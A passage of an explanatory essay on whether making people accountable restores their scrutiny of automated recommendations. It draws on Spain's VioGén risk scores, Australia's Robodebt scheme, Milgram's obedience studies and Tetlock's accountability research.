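# Accountability and psychological distancing: does clear responsibility make people scrutinise automated decisions?

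## What it means to be accountable for a machine-assisted decision

A machine-assisted decision is one that a person takes after software has recommended an answer. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe. Then her husband killed her* (2024) reports that such algorithms help American courts set prison sentences, and that authorities in Britain and the Netherlands have tried using them to find welfare fraud. The person is there partly to catch the software's mistakes, but a long-standing worry is that they will come to feel that the machine decided, and so will check less. Psychologists call this feeling of remoteness from one's own decision psychological distancing. One proposed remedy is accountability, in which the person learns that they may have to justify the decision to someone who can reward or penalise them. Some researchers expect this to restore scrutiny, meaning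 checks that separate right recommendations from wrong ones. Others expect only more effort or more self-protection, and still others object that it moves blame onto people who control very little.

### A risk score near Seville

In the early hours of 17 September 2016, Stefany González Escarraman, aged 26, went to a Guardia Civil police post near Seville with a medical certificate of her injuries and asked for a protection order against her husband, who had punched and choked her. Officers interviewed her for about five hours and entered what they learned into VioGén, the system that Spain's Interior Ministry has used since 2007 to estimate the risk of repeated violence against women. As the legal scholar Estévez Mendoza explains in *Inteligencia artificial y violencia contra las mujeres*, the officer fills in a questionnaire, the software converts the answers into one of five risk levels,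 and the officer is then prompted on screen to say whether they agree. The officer can raise the level but cannot lower it. The software rated Escarraman's risk at the lowest level, and the officers did not raise it. A judge refused the protection order, citing the risk level, the husband's lack of a criminal record and the couple's conflicting accounts. About a month later, her husband stabbed her to death.

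Several people contributed to the decision that she was safe. The ministry's experts had chosen how much each answer counted, the officers chose the answers and accepted the result, and the judge relied on it. Susana Pavlou, who co-authored a European Union report on VioGén, told The New York Times that the algorithm "kind of absolves the police of any responsibility" for assessing the situation. Ujué Agudo, a Spanish researcher who studies how AI influences human decisions, told the same newspaper that people credit the system when it succeeds and blame human monitoring when it fails. Both can be right, because Pavlou is talking about the responsibility officers accept and Agudo about the blame others give them afterwards.

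### Four senses of "responsible"

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, warn that arguments about who is responsible for AI go wrong when people don't specify which sense of "responsible" they mean. Building on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, they distinguish causal, role, legal and moral responsibility. The psychological question also requires a sense missing from their list, the person's own feeling of responsibility.

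Causal responsibility means having been a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that together sufficed for the result. Software can be a cause by this test. Escarraman's risk level was a cause only if protection would have stopped her husband, which is hard to know. Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated low risk in 2022, did obtain a restraining order, but her husband largely ignored it and killed her.

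Felt responsibility is a person's own sense that a decision and its outcome are theirs. The officers near Seville may have felt fully responsible for Escarraman's safety or not responsible at all, and the court did not need to determine which. Psychological distancing can weaken this kind of responsibility. Mary Cummings uses the term "moral buffer" for an interface or process that makes such distancing easy.

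Assigned responsibility comes from an instruction, a job description, a contract or a law, and corresponds roughly to what Porter and colleagues call role-responsibility. Spanish police formally have this responsibility, since they are taught to overrule VioGén when the evidence warrants it. People can be assigned a responsibility for years without feeling responsible.

Legal liability means exposure to punishment or to a claim for compensation, and it can fall on someone who never saw the file. The Local's *Spanish court orders compensation for gender victim's family* (2020) reports that in 2020 Spain's National Court ordered the Interior Ministry to pay Escarraman's family €180,000. The money came from state funds, not from an individual officer. Liability usually requires causation, but *What's my role?* (2024), a study of responsibility for safety-critical AI, notes that a party can be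 vicariously responsible without having causally contributed. A familiar example is an employer who has to pay for an employee's wrong.

Moral responsibility, the remaining sense in Porter and colleagues' scheme, concerns who deserves blame. It is easily confused with the other senses. In a later case, a woman named Lina died after VioGén had rated her case medium risk. A Spanish chief inspector said in the BBC's *Police algorithm said Lina was at 'medium' risk. Then she was killed* that the only guilty party was the killer. That may well be true of guilt, but it leaves open whether anyone had the job of noticing the danger, and whether they did it.

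### Accountable to whom, for what, and since when

Psychologists use "accountability" more narrowly than politicians do. *An accountability account* (Hall, Frink and Buckley, 2015) defines it as a person's expectation that an audience may evaluate their decision and ask for an explanation, and that rewards or penalties will depend on the verdict. By this definition, an officer who believes an inspector may check their files is accountable even if no one ever does, whereas an officer who doesn't know that an inspector is sampling their files is not accountable.

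Accountability also differs from felt responsibility because it involves an outside audience. An officer can expect an audit and still feel that the computer made the choice, or expect no questions from anyone and still feel responsible for the case. Those who propose accountability as a remedy hope that expecting an audit will make officers feel that the decision is theirs, and that this feeling will lead to better checks, but either step could fail.

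Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter written with intelligence analysts in mind, summarise the variables in one question: who must answer to whom for what, under which rules and with what consequences. The audience matters because the person deciding may know its opinions in advance. An officer who knows that the captain dislikes overrides can please the captain by accepting the machine's recommendation without weighing the evidence. Timing matters because a person who learns of an audit only after deciding can no longer change how they decided, only how they justify it.

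Accountability comes in two main kinds, depending on what people must answer for. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) defines process accountability as the expectation of having to justify the effort and strategy that went into a decision. Under outcome accountability, people expect to answer for the result, regardless of how they reached it. Hybrids combine the two. Process accountability ranges from rules for every step to an open request for one's reasons. Researchers disagree about which kind of accountability produces better judgement.

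Both kinds of reasoning appear in the Escarraman ruling. The court accepted that the officers had followed the police protocol but held that the lowest risk level had proved inadequate in view of the murder, which is a judgement by outcome. It also drew on a dissent by four members of the Council of State, the government's advisory body, who objected to the process. They thought the officers had not applied the protocol properly, because they had looked for no witnesses and had not given due weight to the medical certificate, to an earlier complaint of threats or to Escarraman's statement that her husband had forced her to have sex. The dissent is more useful for understanding scrutiny because it concerns evidence the officers could have weighed, or at least looked for, before anyone knew the outcome. By the ministry's figures, abusers have killed about 0.03% of reported victims after a VioGén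 assessment, and an event that rare will sometimes follow even a careful assessment.

### Two ways of going wrong with a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated recommendation instead of looking for and weighing the evidence oneself. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka divides the resulting mistakes into two types. An omission error is missing a problem because the automated aid did not report it. A commission error is following a wrong automated recommendation without checking it against other available evidence, or despite that evidence. Skitka's participants did a simulated flying task with gauges they knew to be accurate and an automated aid they knew to be fallible. Skitka scored an omission error if a gauge went into the red, the aid gave no alert and the participant did nothing, and a commission error if the participant took an action that the aid recommended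 but the gauges contradicted.

Risk scores make it somewhat harder to distinguish following a wrong output from missing a danger that the software did not flag. VioGén always returns a level, so an officer who accepts "negligible" for a badly beaten woman does both. Accepting a wrong score does not always involve automation bias. An officer who had interviewed the neighbours, weighed everything and still agreed with the score would have made an ordinary error of judgement.

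### Why effort is not scrutiny

Effort is the time and work that a person spends on a decision, and it may or may not help them find errors. In an invented example, a reviewer receives 100 recommendations, of which 10 are wrong. Each override either corrects a wrong recommendation or replaces a right one with a wrong answer.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden (of 10) | Right recommendations overridden (of 90) | Right answers at the end |
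|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Overrides 20 at random | 2 on average | 18 on average | 74 on average |
| Overrides selectively | 7 | 3 | 94 |

Even if the random reviewer spent an hour on every file and wrote a page of reasons for each override, there would still be 16 fewer right answers than with no review. The selective reviewer overrides half as often, and the result is four more right answers than with no review.

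Signal detection theory, a standard tool for studying how people tell signals from noise, can describe the difference. The hit rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right ones that the reviewer overrides. A reviewer who accepts everything has a rate of 0% on both, one who overrides at random has 20% on both, and the selective reviewer has a hit rate of 70% and a false-alarm rate of about 3%.

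From these two rates researchers calculate two quantities, and Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the usual formulas. Sensitivity, the ability to tell wrong recommendations from right ones, is d′ = Z(H) − Z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate and Z converts a rate into a position on the normal curve. The criterion, c = −0.5[Z(H) + Z(F)], describes how much evidence the person wants before acting; in this example, a lower c means a greater general readiness to override. The random reviewer has a d′ of exactly zero. The selective reviewer's is 0.52 − (−1.83), or about 2.4, with a c of about 0.65. (For the reviewer who accepts everything the formulas break down, since Z of zero is minus infinity, and experimenters have to adjust such rates slightly.)

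Suppose the selective reviewer hears that an auditor is coming and becomes readier to override, but no better at telling good recommendations from bad. If c falls to zero while d′ stays the same, the hit rate rises to about 88% and the false-alarm rate to about 12%. The reviewer now catches roughly 9 of the 10 machine errors instead of 7, but also wrongly overrides about 11 good recommendations. The reviewer finishes with 88 right answers, fewer than the person who never checked anything. The number of machine errors caught is therefore a poor measure of performance unless false alarms are counted too.

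Tetlock and Mellers make the same point about forecasters who must say which countries are secretly acquiring nuclear weapons. Three equally skilled forecasters can make very different mistakes because one dreads false alarms, another dreads misses and another minds both equally. Unless accountability changes what information people take in or how they process it, it can only change the mix of errors. That can still be worthwhile. A needless police patrol does far less harm than a death, so officers who raised more VioGén levels might save lives without becoming any better at judging risk. But a commander in Seville told The New York Times that about 20 new cases arrive each day and that protecting every victim would be impossible. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection directly to human oversight, with inaccurate and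 unfair outputs as the signals the overseer must detect.

### What experiments measure

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews the measures researchers use to study how people decide with AI advice. Its standard of "appropriate reliance" requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. This is close to scrutiny as defined above. Many common measures do not meet that standard.

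| Measure | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Time per decision | Effort | Whether the time went into evidence or into preparing a defence |
| Information opened | Search beyond the recommendation | Whether the person understood and weighed it |
| Override or agreement rate | Readiness to depart from the machine | Whether the overrides were justified |
| Final accuracy | How well person and machine do together | How much the person's checks contributed |
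| Wrong advice accepted (over-reliance) and right advice rejected (under-reliance) | Both error rates, separately | Whether the person deferred or would have given the same answer alone |
| d′ and c | Ability to discriminate, apart from readiness to override | Why either one changed |

The override rate is the easiest of these to misread. Spanish officials say that police accept VioGén's scores about 95% of the time, and critics quoted by the BBC suggest that officers are abdicating the decision. They may be, but we can't tell from the acceptance rate alone. It would be 95% if officers raised exactly the 5% of scores that were too low, but also if they raised 5% at random.

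Over-reliance is hard to measure because a person who accepts a machine's mistake might have made the same mistake unaided. Most of the experiments that Raees and Papangelis review deal with this by having participants answer first, then see the advice, then revise. Researchers can then count how often participants keep a right answer after wrong advice and how often they correct a wrong answer after right advice. This order makes the experiments somewhat less realistic, since VioGén's officers, for example, see the computed level before they settle on one of their own. It may also make participants more careful than they would be at work, because Agudo recommends deciding before seeing the advice as a way to improve decisions.

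None of these measures captures felt responsibility, so researchers mostly have to ask participants about it. Skitka had participants rate statements on a seven-point scale, including one that the aid had let them off-load responsibility for the gauges. Participants give such answers after the task, and the answers may be partly excuses.

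## How automation can distance people from decisions and spread responsibility

Concern that people will shift their responsibility onto machines predates police risk scores. In 1983 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer who studied how people supervise automated systems, warned with two co-authors that users "may feel that the machine is in complete control" and disclaim accountability for errors. In 1996 Sheridan was still uneasy about people "blissfully trusting the technology". Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, quotes both warnings and tries to explain how such a feeling could arise. Some parts of the explanation have much better evidence than others.

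### How a moral buffer forms

Cummings starts with physical distance. By 2006 the American military had fired missiles in Iraq that could hit a target from over 1,000 miles away, and it was developing weapons that an operator could redirect in flight within minutes. Such an operator knows that people may die but is far away from them. The military historian Dave Grossman, on whom Cummings relies, reports virtually no cases of people refusing to fire from a long distance, but a significant number of refusals in hand-to-hand combat. Distance may well explain part of this difference, but his comparison can't show how much, because a soldier fighting hand to hand is also in much more danger than someone launching a missile.

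Emotional distance can exist without physical distance. Grossman thinks a video screen or a thermal sight makes killing easier by putting a mechanical layer between the shooter and the victim. Cummings extends the idea to software design, using the example of a military mission-planning program whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. She thinks the dog could make planners feel more detached from the deaths they were planning, though she offers no evidence that it changed anyone's plan.

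Distance might explain why someone feels little about a decision, but it doesn't explain why they would accept a computer's answer. Cummings suggests that people may come to see software as a legitimate authority, meaning a source entitled to direct them, if it is usually right and their institution is used to relying on it. The main example is APACHE (Acute Physiology and Chronic Health Evaluation), a tool hospitals use to judge when an illness has reached the stage where treatment would be futile. Its designers recommended that doctors use it only for consultation when deciding whether to withdraw life support. That limit makes sense because APACHE predicts better for groups than for individuals. If 95 of every 100 patients with a given score die, the score does not identify the five who would live.

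Cummings warns that after the tool has been right many times, overworked staff may start to use its recommendation as a rule of thumb, and then as the default. When they turn off a patient's life support, they can tell themselves that the computer made the decision. Cummings presents this as a possibility and names no hospital where it happened. Staff would not need to be in awe of the software to rely on it. Spatola (2026) argues in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that relying on a system becomes rational when time is short, managers set productivity targets and superiors endorse the system.

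The last part of the argument is that people treat computers as agents that act for themselves. Airline pilots ask "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" about their flight automation. Research that Cummings cites found that people tend to see automation this way when it acts without human intervention and gives them little feedback. Cummings also reports that when Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett interviewed 29 male computer science students, the students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors.

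This seems to be the weakest part. A pilot who asks what the automation is doing may only be using convenient shorthand. And it doesn't follow from blaming the computer that someone blames themselves less, because responsibility is not a fixed quantity that people have to divide up. Two burglars can each be fully responsible for the same burglary. The students might have thought that the computer and its user were both at fault. Cummings needs the further claim that responsibility given to the machine comes out of the user's own share, and an interview about computers in general doesn't test that. (Experimenters have since asked people directly how responsible they feel after working with AI.)

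Bad decisions that look like the result of a moral buffer can have other causes. During the Iraq war, American Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people. The operators had too little training, their displays were confusing, and they had only ten seconds to veto the computer's solution. Even an operator who felt entirely responsible might have failed to stop the launch.

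### Passing responsibility up and passing it around

Cummings distinguishes a moral buffer from moral disengagement, a related term from the psychologist Albert Bandura. Moral disengagement happens in people's minds when they switch off the self-censure that would normally stop them from behaving badly. A moral buffer is something external that can make this easier. A buffer might therefore affect someone with no bad conduct to excuse, such as a doctor who wants the best for a patient and finds the choice unbearable. Designers can also change a buffer, for example by redesigning a screen, more easily than they can change a person's conscience.

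Bandura described several ways of disengaging, two of which concern responsibility. In displacement, people see their actions as dictated by an authority and hold that authority responsible, as when a doctor thinks "APACHE decided". In diffusion, several people share the work or the decision and each feels only a little responsible, as when a doctor, a nurse and an administrator each assume that one of the others has checked APACHE's estimate. The two problems probably need different remedies. The lone doctor needs to see the decision as their own, while the three colleagues need to agree on who checks the estimate.

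Social loafing, the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, is closely related to diffusion of responsibility. Cummings cites a 1993 review by Steven Karau and Kipling Williams to show that people working collectively feel less responsible for the task. She suggests that a computer could become another member of the group, so users could off-load responsibility onto the software as well as onto their colleagues. Cummings recommends involving as few people as possible in each decision, which may conflict with efforts to make a system safer by adding another human reviewer. But she also admits that researchers knew little about whether people lose a sense of *moral* responsibility when they work together through computers.

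Software is fairly similar to a colleague in how it affects people's effort. If I know that the same mistakes are already being looked for, my own search seems less necessary, and it makes little difference whether a colleague or a program is doing the looking. The comparison works less well for blame, because a program can't lose its job or apologise to a family.

Loafing can also go unnoticed, because results may improve even as people check less. Suppose a pharmacist working alone misses 10 of every 100 dangerous prescriptions, and a warning program also misses 10, independently of the pharmacist. Together, they would miss about one in 100 if the pharmacist stayed as careful as before. If the pharmacist relaxed and missed half of the dangerous prescriptions, about five would get past both. That is five times as many, but still half as many as before the hospital bought the program. The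 hospital would see an improvement and might never learn that its pharmacist was checking less carefully.

### What Milgram's experiments add

Cummings's best-known evidence for the effect of remoteness is Stanley Milgram's obedience research at Yale in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told volunteers to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for mistakes on a memory test. The learner was an actor and the shocks were fake. According to Cummings, 70% of the volunteers refused to give the shocks when they could see the learner, compared with 35% when the learner was remote.

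In *Meta-Milgram*, Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014) compiled the results of Milgram's many conditions from his handwritten data sheets. Four of the conditions, with 40 people in each, varied the learner's distance from the participant.

| Where the learner was | Continued to 450 volts | Stopped earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Another room, no cries | 26 | 35% |
| Another room, cries audible | 25 | 37.5% |
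| Same room | 16 | 60% |
| Same room, with the teacher holding the learner's hand to the shock plate | 12 | 70% |

The 70% figure is correct, but it comes from the condition in which teachers had to touch the learner. When they could only see and hear him, 60% stopped. "Refused" is also a little misleading, since it counts everyone who stopped before the maximum shock, even those who had already given many shocks.

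The general pattern holds after these corrections. Across 21 conditions and 740 people, Haslam and colleagues found that fewer teachers continued to the end when the learner was closer, even after allowing for other differences between conditions. Surprisingly, teachers who could hear the learner screaming through the wall were almost as likely to continue as teachers who couldn't. If that carries over to software, a written reminder that real people are affected may not achieve much.

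The exact numbers warrant caution. The psychologist Tomasz Grzyb points out in Medical Xpress (2024) that Milgram ran his conditions at different times and compared them afterwards. Haslam and colleagues add that the experimenter often departed from his script and that many participants doubted the set-up. Moving the learner next door also left the teacher alone with the experimenter, which may have made it harder to object.

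A bigger problem is that Milgram studied orders, while most decision software gives advice. His results suggest that this difference matters a great deal. In the conditions where nobody told the teacher to raise the voltage, 12% went to the maximum, compared with 49% in the rest. When teachers could choose the shock level themselves, only one in 40 went that far, even though the learner was in another room. Distance alone hardly ever led people to give the maximum shock, but it seems to have weakened their resistance to someone who was pressing them to do so.

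Two smaller conditions come closer to advice. In both, the experimenter left, and another apparent volunteer, secretly working for Milgram, proposed the shock levels. When the experimenter had put this person in charge, 11 of 20 teachers continued to the end, compared with 4 of 20 when the person merely made suggestions. I wouldn't rely on the exact difference with groups that small, but it fits the idea that an adviser's official standing matters.

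By that reasoning, Milgram's work is more relevant to software that an institution has given authority over decisions, such as a risk score that officers are not allowed to lower, than to suggestions they can freely ignore.

Milgram's teachers also had plenty of signs that something was wrong, whereas people who accept a bad recommendation usually don't know it is bad. Obedience research may help explain why someone goes through with a decision they already doubt, but it explains little about why someone never looks for reasons to doubt it, which is the failure that scrutiny is supposed to prevent.

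Cummings doesn't mention the condition most relevant to diffusion of responsibility, in which the volunteer read out the test questions while another person pressed the switch. In that condition, 37 of 40 volunteers stayed to the end, compared with 25 of 40 in the standard version, where volunteers pressed the switch themselves. A clerk who enters data into a system that then sends out the penalty is in a similar position. The result doesn't isolate the effect of diffusion, though, because these volunteers both shared the task and never gave a shock themselves.

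### Robodebt

Experiments of this kind last about an hour and mostly involve strangers, whereas Australia's Robodebt scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and involved two government departments, a Cabinet committee and thousands of files. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations in its *Report* (2023). The scheme was not technically an AI system, as the lawyer Raymond Sun notes in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. Its designers also wanted to take people out of the process rather than advise them. It is therefore better evidence of how responsibility spreads through an organisation than of how one reviewer treats a recommendation.

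The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains the method. The Department of Human Services took a welfare recipient's annual income from tax records, spread it evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. If the average was higher, the recipient had to prove that it was wrong or repay the difference in benefits. Someone who earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost their job and correctly reported no income for the other half, would have an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. They would therefore appear to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight they were out of work. The government eventually repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, according to the inquiry's findings in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

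Officials at Human Services designed the proposal. Macdonald (2023) recounts in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report* that Tenille Collins, an assistant director there, had reservations in 2014 because nobody had tested it. The Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had meanwhile advised that using averages in this way was unlawful. The Royal Commission found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, knew of this advice and knew that the plan still relied on averaging. The National Anti-Corruption Commission concluded that Withnell intentionally misled Social Services officials while they were preparing the proposal for Cabinet.

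The government didn't buy the scheme from an outside firm, so the closest equivalent to a buyer was the Cabinet committee that approved it in March 2015. The committee had 51 social services proposals to consider. The paper its members received didn't mention averaging and stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed". They could blame the departments that had briefed them. Scott Morrison had submitted the proposal as Minister for Social Services. When the anti-corruption investigation cleared him of corrupt conduct in 2026, he again blamed department officials and insisted that ministers must be able to rely on their advice, AAP reports.

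Senior managers had more warning, because the scheme's pilot implied that about 60% of the planned reviews would produce debts that were probably inaccurate. But the people in charge were counting completed reviews and savings. The Australian Public Service Commission's *Centralised Code of Conduct Inquiry Taskforce* (2024) found that 12 current and former officials had broken the public service's code of conduct 97 times. It describes very senior leaders blaming their peers, bosses and junior staff when investigators asked them to explain themselves. Others blamed their workload. It also describes each official as working towards a shared goal, in effect "doing their job".

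Managers could also cite a favourable outside review. In April 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the system was operating consistently with the law. But the Ombudsman had relied on what officials said, and the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation.

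Front-line staff knew a good deal about Robodebt's problems but had very little control over the system. One long-serving worker told a journalist in January 2017 that colleagues had warned of incorrect debts. According to a summary of that worker's allegations reproduced by Self Employed Australia, staff were not allowed to check the automated result against evidence the recipient had already supplied. *More Robodebt frontline staff accounts posted ahead of Royal Commission's final report* (Johnson, 2023) describes anonymous submissions in which other workers wrote that they and their bosses had known the debt recovery was illegal. These workers had more justification than most for saying that they were following instructions. They were also the most likely to become what Elish (2019) calls a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for a system they barely controlled.

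Some of the blame fell on "the system". The summary of the worker's allegations lists five main "system errors", but one of them, a set of directions that stopped staff from correcting mistakes, was a management decision. Human Services paused the scheme in January 2017 to improve how recipients experienced it, then resumed with averaging still in place, as though the website were the problem. Nataliya Ilyushina, a researcher quoted in RMIT's *Robodebt Royal Commission final report is handed down*, argues that people misjudged what the machine could do and that the machine itself did not fail. Ilyushina is surely right about the central fault, since the software divided by 26 because officials had decided that it should.

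Still, Robodebt is much better evidence for diffusion of responsibility than for the idea that people blame computers. The finger-pointing that the Australian Public Service Commission describes was mostly at other people. Officials also shifted the burden to recipients, telling the Ombudsman in 2018 that they used averages only when customers had not taken the opportunity to provide information. Finger-pointing years later does not prove that anyone felt less responsible at the time, because people facing an inquiry have good reason to share out the blame. Distancing is also a poor explanation for Withnell's and Wilson's conduct, because someone who deliberately misleads a colleague or an investigator has usually understood the problem.

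Automation removed the people who might have noticed problems. Before 2015, compliance officers examined each file, spoke to recipients and could ask employers for records. The podcast *The woman who exposed Robodebt*, which features one of those officers, Colleen Taylor, describes how staff used to write off debts when they could see that someone had not meant to defraud the government. Under Robodebt, a debt could arise without any official looking at the person's circumstances.

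### When distance is useful

Cummings accepts that police officers, medical staff and soldiers need some emotional distance to do their jobs. A doctor who grieved for every patient as they would for a relative might not be able to work in intensive care for long. A tool like APACHE may also help families and staff face a decision that somebody has to make.

Distance can also make decisions fairer by reducing favouritism. In one condition of Milgram's research, the learner was a friend or relative of the teacher. Haslam and colleagues report that 3 of 20 teachers in that condition continued to the end, compared with 44% in the other conditions. Sparing a friend from electric shocks is admirable, but an official who spares friends from debts while pursuing strangers is corrupt. An automated rule that treats everyone alike prevents this. Even the kindness of the old compliance officers may have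 varied from one officer to another.

Cummings replies that keeping an emotional distance to protect oneself or one's team differs from using technology to make killing more palatable. She grants that mission planners are under great stress but denies that making the work seem fun with a cartoon dog is the way to relieve it. Her distinction depends on what the distance is for, but one screen can serve both purposes. A drone operator's display may protect the operator from trauma and also make it easier to fire.

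The effect of distance may depend on what the person is distant from. An examiner who marks papers without seeing the names is distant from the students but still reads every answer and decides the mark, so hiding the names prevents favouritism without reducing scrutiny. An examiner who was told that a computer had already settled the marks would feel less like the one deciding and have less reason to read the answers. Treating everyone alike does not guarantee fairness. Robodebt applied the same calculation to everyone, and it produced wrong results for people with irregular earnings.

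Distress is harder to deal with, because people can't fully grasp the harm they might do if they are shielded from thinking about it. One answer is to change who faces it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that senior staff at Services Australia, the successor to Human Services, spend some time in front-line roles. The people who design and run such schemes would then meet those who receive the letters, without adding to the distress of the workers who already meet them every day.

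## The argument that felt responsibility restores scrutiny

If people check less because a decision no longer feels like theirs, the obvious remedy is to make it theirs again. Before reviewers see a case, their employer tells them that the decision is their own and that someone may ask them to explain it. The argument for expecting this to work runs roughly as follows:

1. Checking a recommendation takes effort and usually turns up nothing, so people often skip it.
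2. People who expect to answer for an error have more reason to check.
3. People who expect questions think of objections in advance, and so look for evidence against the recommendation.
4. That search exposes the machine's errors.

If all four are true, accountable reviewers should catch more machine errors. Most of the early evidence is about how people think when they expect to be questioned, and it comes from experiments that involved no machine.

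### Why people skip the check

Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger (1989), in *Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability*, assume, rather than show experimentally, that people are "cognitive misers" who like to make up their minds quickly and easily. Tetlock and Boettger (1989), in *Accountability*, add that people are misers much of the time but not always, and that a lot depends on the situation. The case for accountability as a remedy relies on that qualification, since accountability couldn't help if people were equally lazy in every situation.

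People who review machine recommendations are strongly tempted to be lazy. If the software is wrong in 2% of cases, someone who checks everything will check 49 correct recommendations for every wrong one. More than a third of reviewers would encounter no errors in their first 50 cases.

The effort of checking can't be the whole explanation, though. Cummings cites an earlier flight simulation by Skitka and colleagues in which 39 of 40 people followed wrong automated directions, even though they could have checked them against the gauges. They also had a tracking task, so looking at the gauges took some attention, but probably not much. Some of them may simply have trusted the aid, or never thought of looking. A stronger motive would help such people only if it also made them think of looking.

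### When checking is worth the trouble

A simple model, invented here for illustration, shows when a self-interested reviewer would check. Checking is worthwhile if

p × d × a × L > c

where p is the chance that the recommendation is wrong, d is the chance that a check would reveal the error, and a is the chance that someone would trace an uncaught error to the reviewer. L is what the reviewer would then lose, and c is the cost of the check. Setting L at 100 and c at 1 means that taking the blame for an error is as bad as doing 100 checks.

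| Situation | p | d | a | Expected gain from checking | Worth a cost of 1? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors are hard to trace | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.32 | No |
| Errors are easy to trace | 0.02 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.44 | Yes |
| The system is more reliable | 0.005 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.36 | No |
| The reviewer can rarely see errors | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.09 | No |

The case for accountability rests on the top two rows. The software, the reviewer's skill and the penalty are the same in both rows, and the reviewer starts checking only because errors have become easier to trace.

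The third row shows a problem with using accountability for very reliable systems. When only one recommendation in 200 is wrong, the reviewer gains just 0.4 from checking, even if exposure is certain (a = 1). With a at 0.9, the employer would have to make the penalty nearly three times as severe before checking became worthwhile for the reviewer. This matters more when errors do serious harm. Suppose each error does 1,000 units of harm to a patient, on the same scale. A check is then worth 0.005 × 0.8 × 1,000 = 4 to patients, four times the burden of checking, but a self-interested reviewer would still skip it.

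Reviewers also act on what they believe p to be. Someone who never checks will rarely discover an error, and so may come to overestimate the system. The employer may encourage this by advertising the system's accuracy. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, note that people generally rely more on accurate advisers, and that critical analysis makes people attend more closely to potentially relevant cues. A stated accuracy rate is one such cue, so a reviewer who expects to be questioned might study it more carefully and then defer more, which could be sensible for the average case.

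Errors that reviewers can't see are harder to deal with. Suppose a reviewer has only the questionnaire answers that the software used, and the victim left out a threat because she was frightened. Rereading the answers won't reveal the threat. If d is 0.05, an employer could make checking worthwhile for the reviewer by raising the penalty to 2,000, which lifts the gain to 1.8. The reviewer would then check every case and still miss 95% of the errors. Letting the reviewer telephone the victim or see her medical records would help more than raising the penalty.

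The model leaves out wrongful overrides, which can also have serious consequences for a reviewer. It also treats a check as a fixed procedure that people either do or don't do, but Tetlock's research suggests that accountability can change how people think during the check.

### Pre-emptive self-criticism

In 1983 the psychologist Philip Tetlock published an experiment on whether accountability reduces the influence of first impressions. Participants received the evidence in a murder case, some starting with the incriminating evidence and others with the evidence for the defence. Tetlock told some participants before they saw any evidence that they would have to justify their judgement. Others learned this only after seeing it, and a third group did not expect to justify their judgement at all.

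Participants who did not expect to be questioned showed a primacy effect, meaning that early evidence influenced them more than the same evidence presented late. They were more inclined to think the defendant guilty if they saw the incriminating evidence first. The effect disappeared among those who knew in advance that they would have to justify themselves, and Tetlock and Boettger report that accountability also improved memory of the evidence. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of Tetlock's later essay, notes that the benefit appeared only when people knew before seeing the evidence that they would be accountable.

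Advance warning seems to have changed how people took in the evidence. The timing result helps to rule out the possibility that accountable people thought no differently and merely gave verdicts that were easier to defend. Participants who learned late that they would be accountable also had to defend their verdicts, but early evidence still swayed them.

Tetlock calls the process "preemptive self-criticism". People who don't know their questioner's views can't prepare by adopting them, so they try to imagine what a well-informed critic might object to. They then pay more attention to evidence that doesn't fit their own view. An officer near Seville who expected questions from an unfamiliar inspector might have imagined being asked why a woman with a medical certificate of her injuries was rated at the lowest level of risk. Having no good answer would have given the officer a reason to look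 for witnesses.

Researchers measure this kind of thinking by asking people to write down their thoughts and scoring the responses for complexity on a seven-point scale. In an example from Tetlock and colleagues, someone who rejects capital punishment because killing is always wrong, and can't see why anyone disagrees, scores 1. Someone torn between the horror of some crimes and the danger of executing an innocent person scores 3. People who also work out how such considerations relate to each other score higher. The scale measures how people reason, so someone can score high and still be wrong.

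The conditions for pre-emptive self-criticism are fairly narrow. People must not know the questioner's views, must be warned that they will be questioned before they see the evidence, and must not have already taken a position. Otherwise, they tend to conform or defend themselves. Offices often fail to meet these conditions. In an interview with Beck (2017), Tetlock observed that in most organisations subordinates answer to their superiors and usually have some idea of what their boss wants. Officials also answer to several audiences at once, unlike most laboratory participants. Tetlock thought the political scientist Alexander George had a promising approach, in which advocates from different parts of an organisation hold a structured debate while its leaders keep their own views to themselves. Managers could use part of this approach by not telling reviewers how many overrides they hope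 to see.

### From a murder trial to a machine

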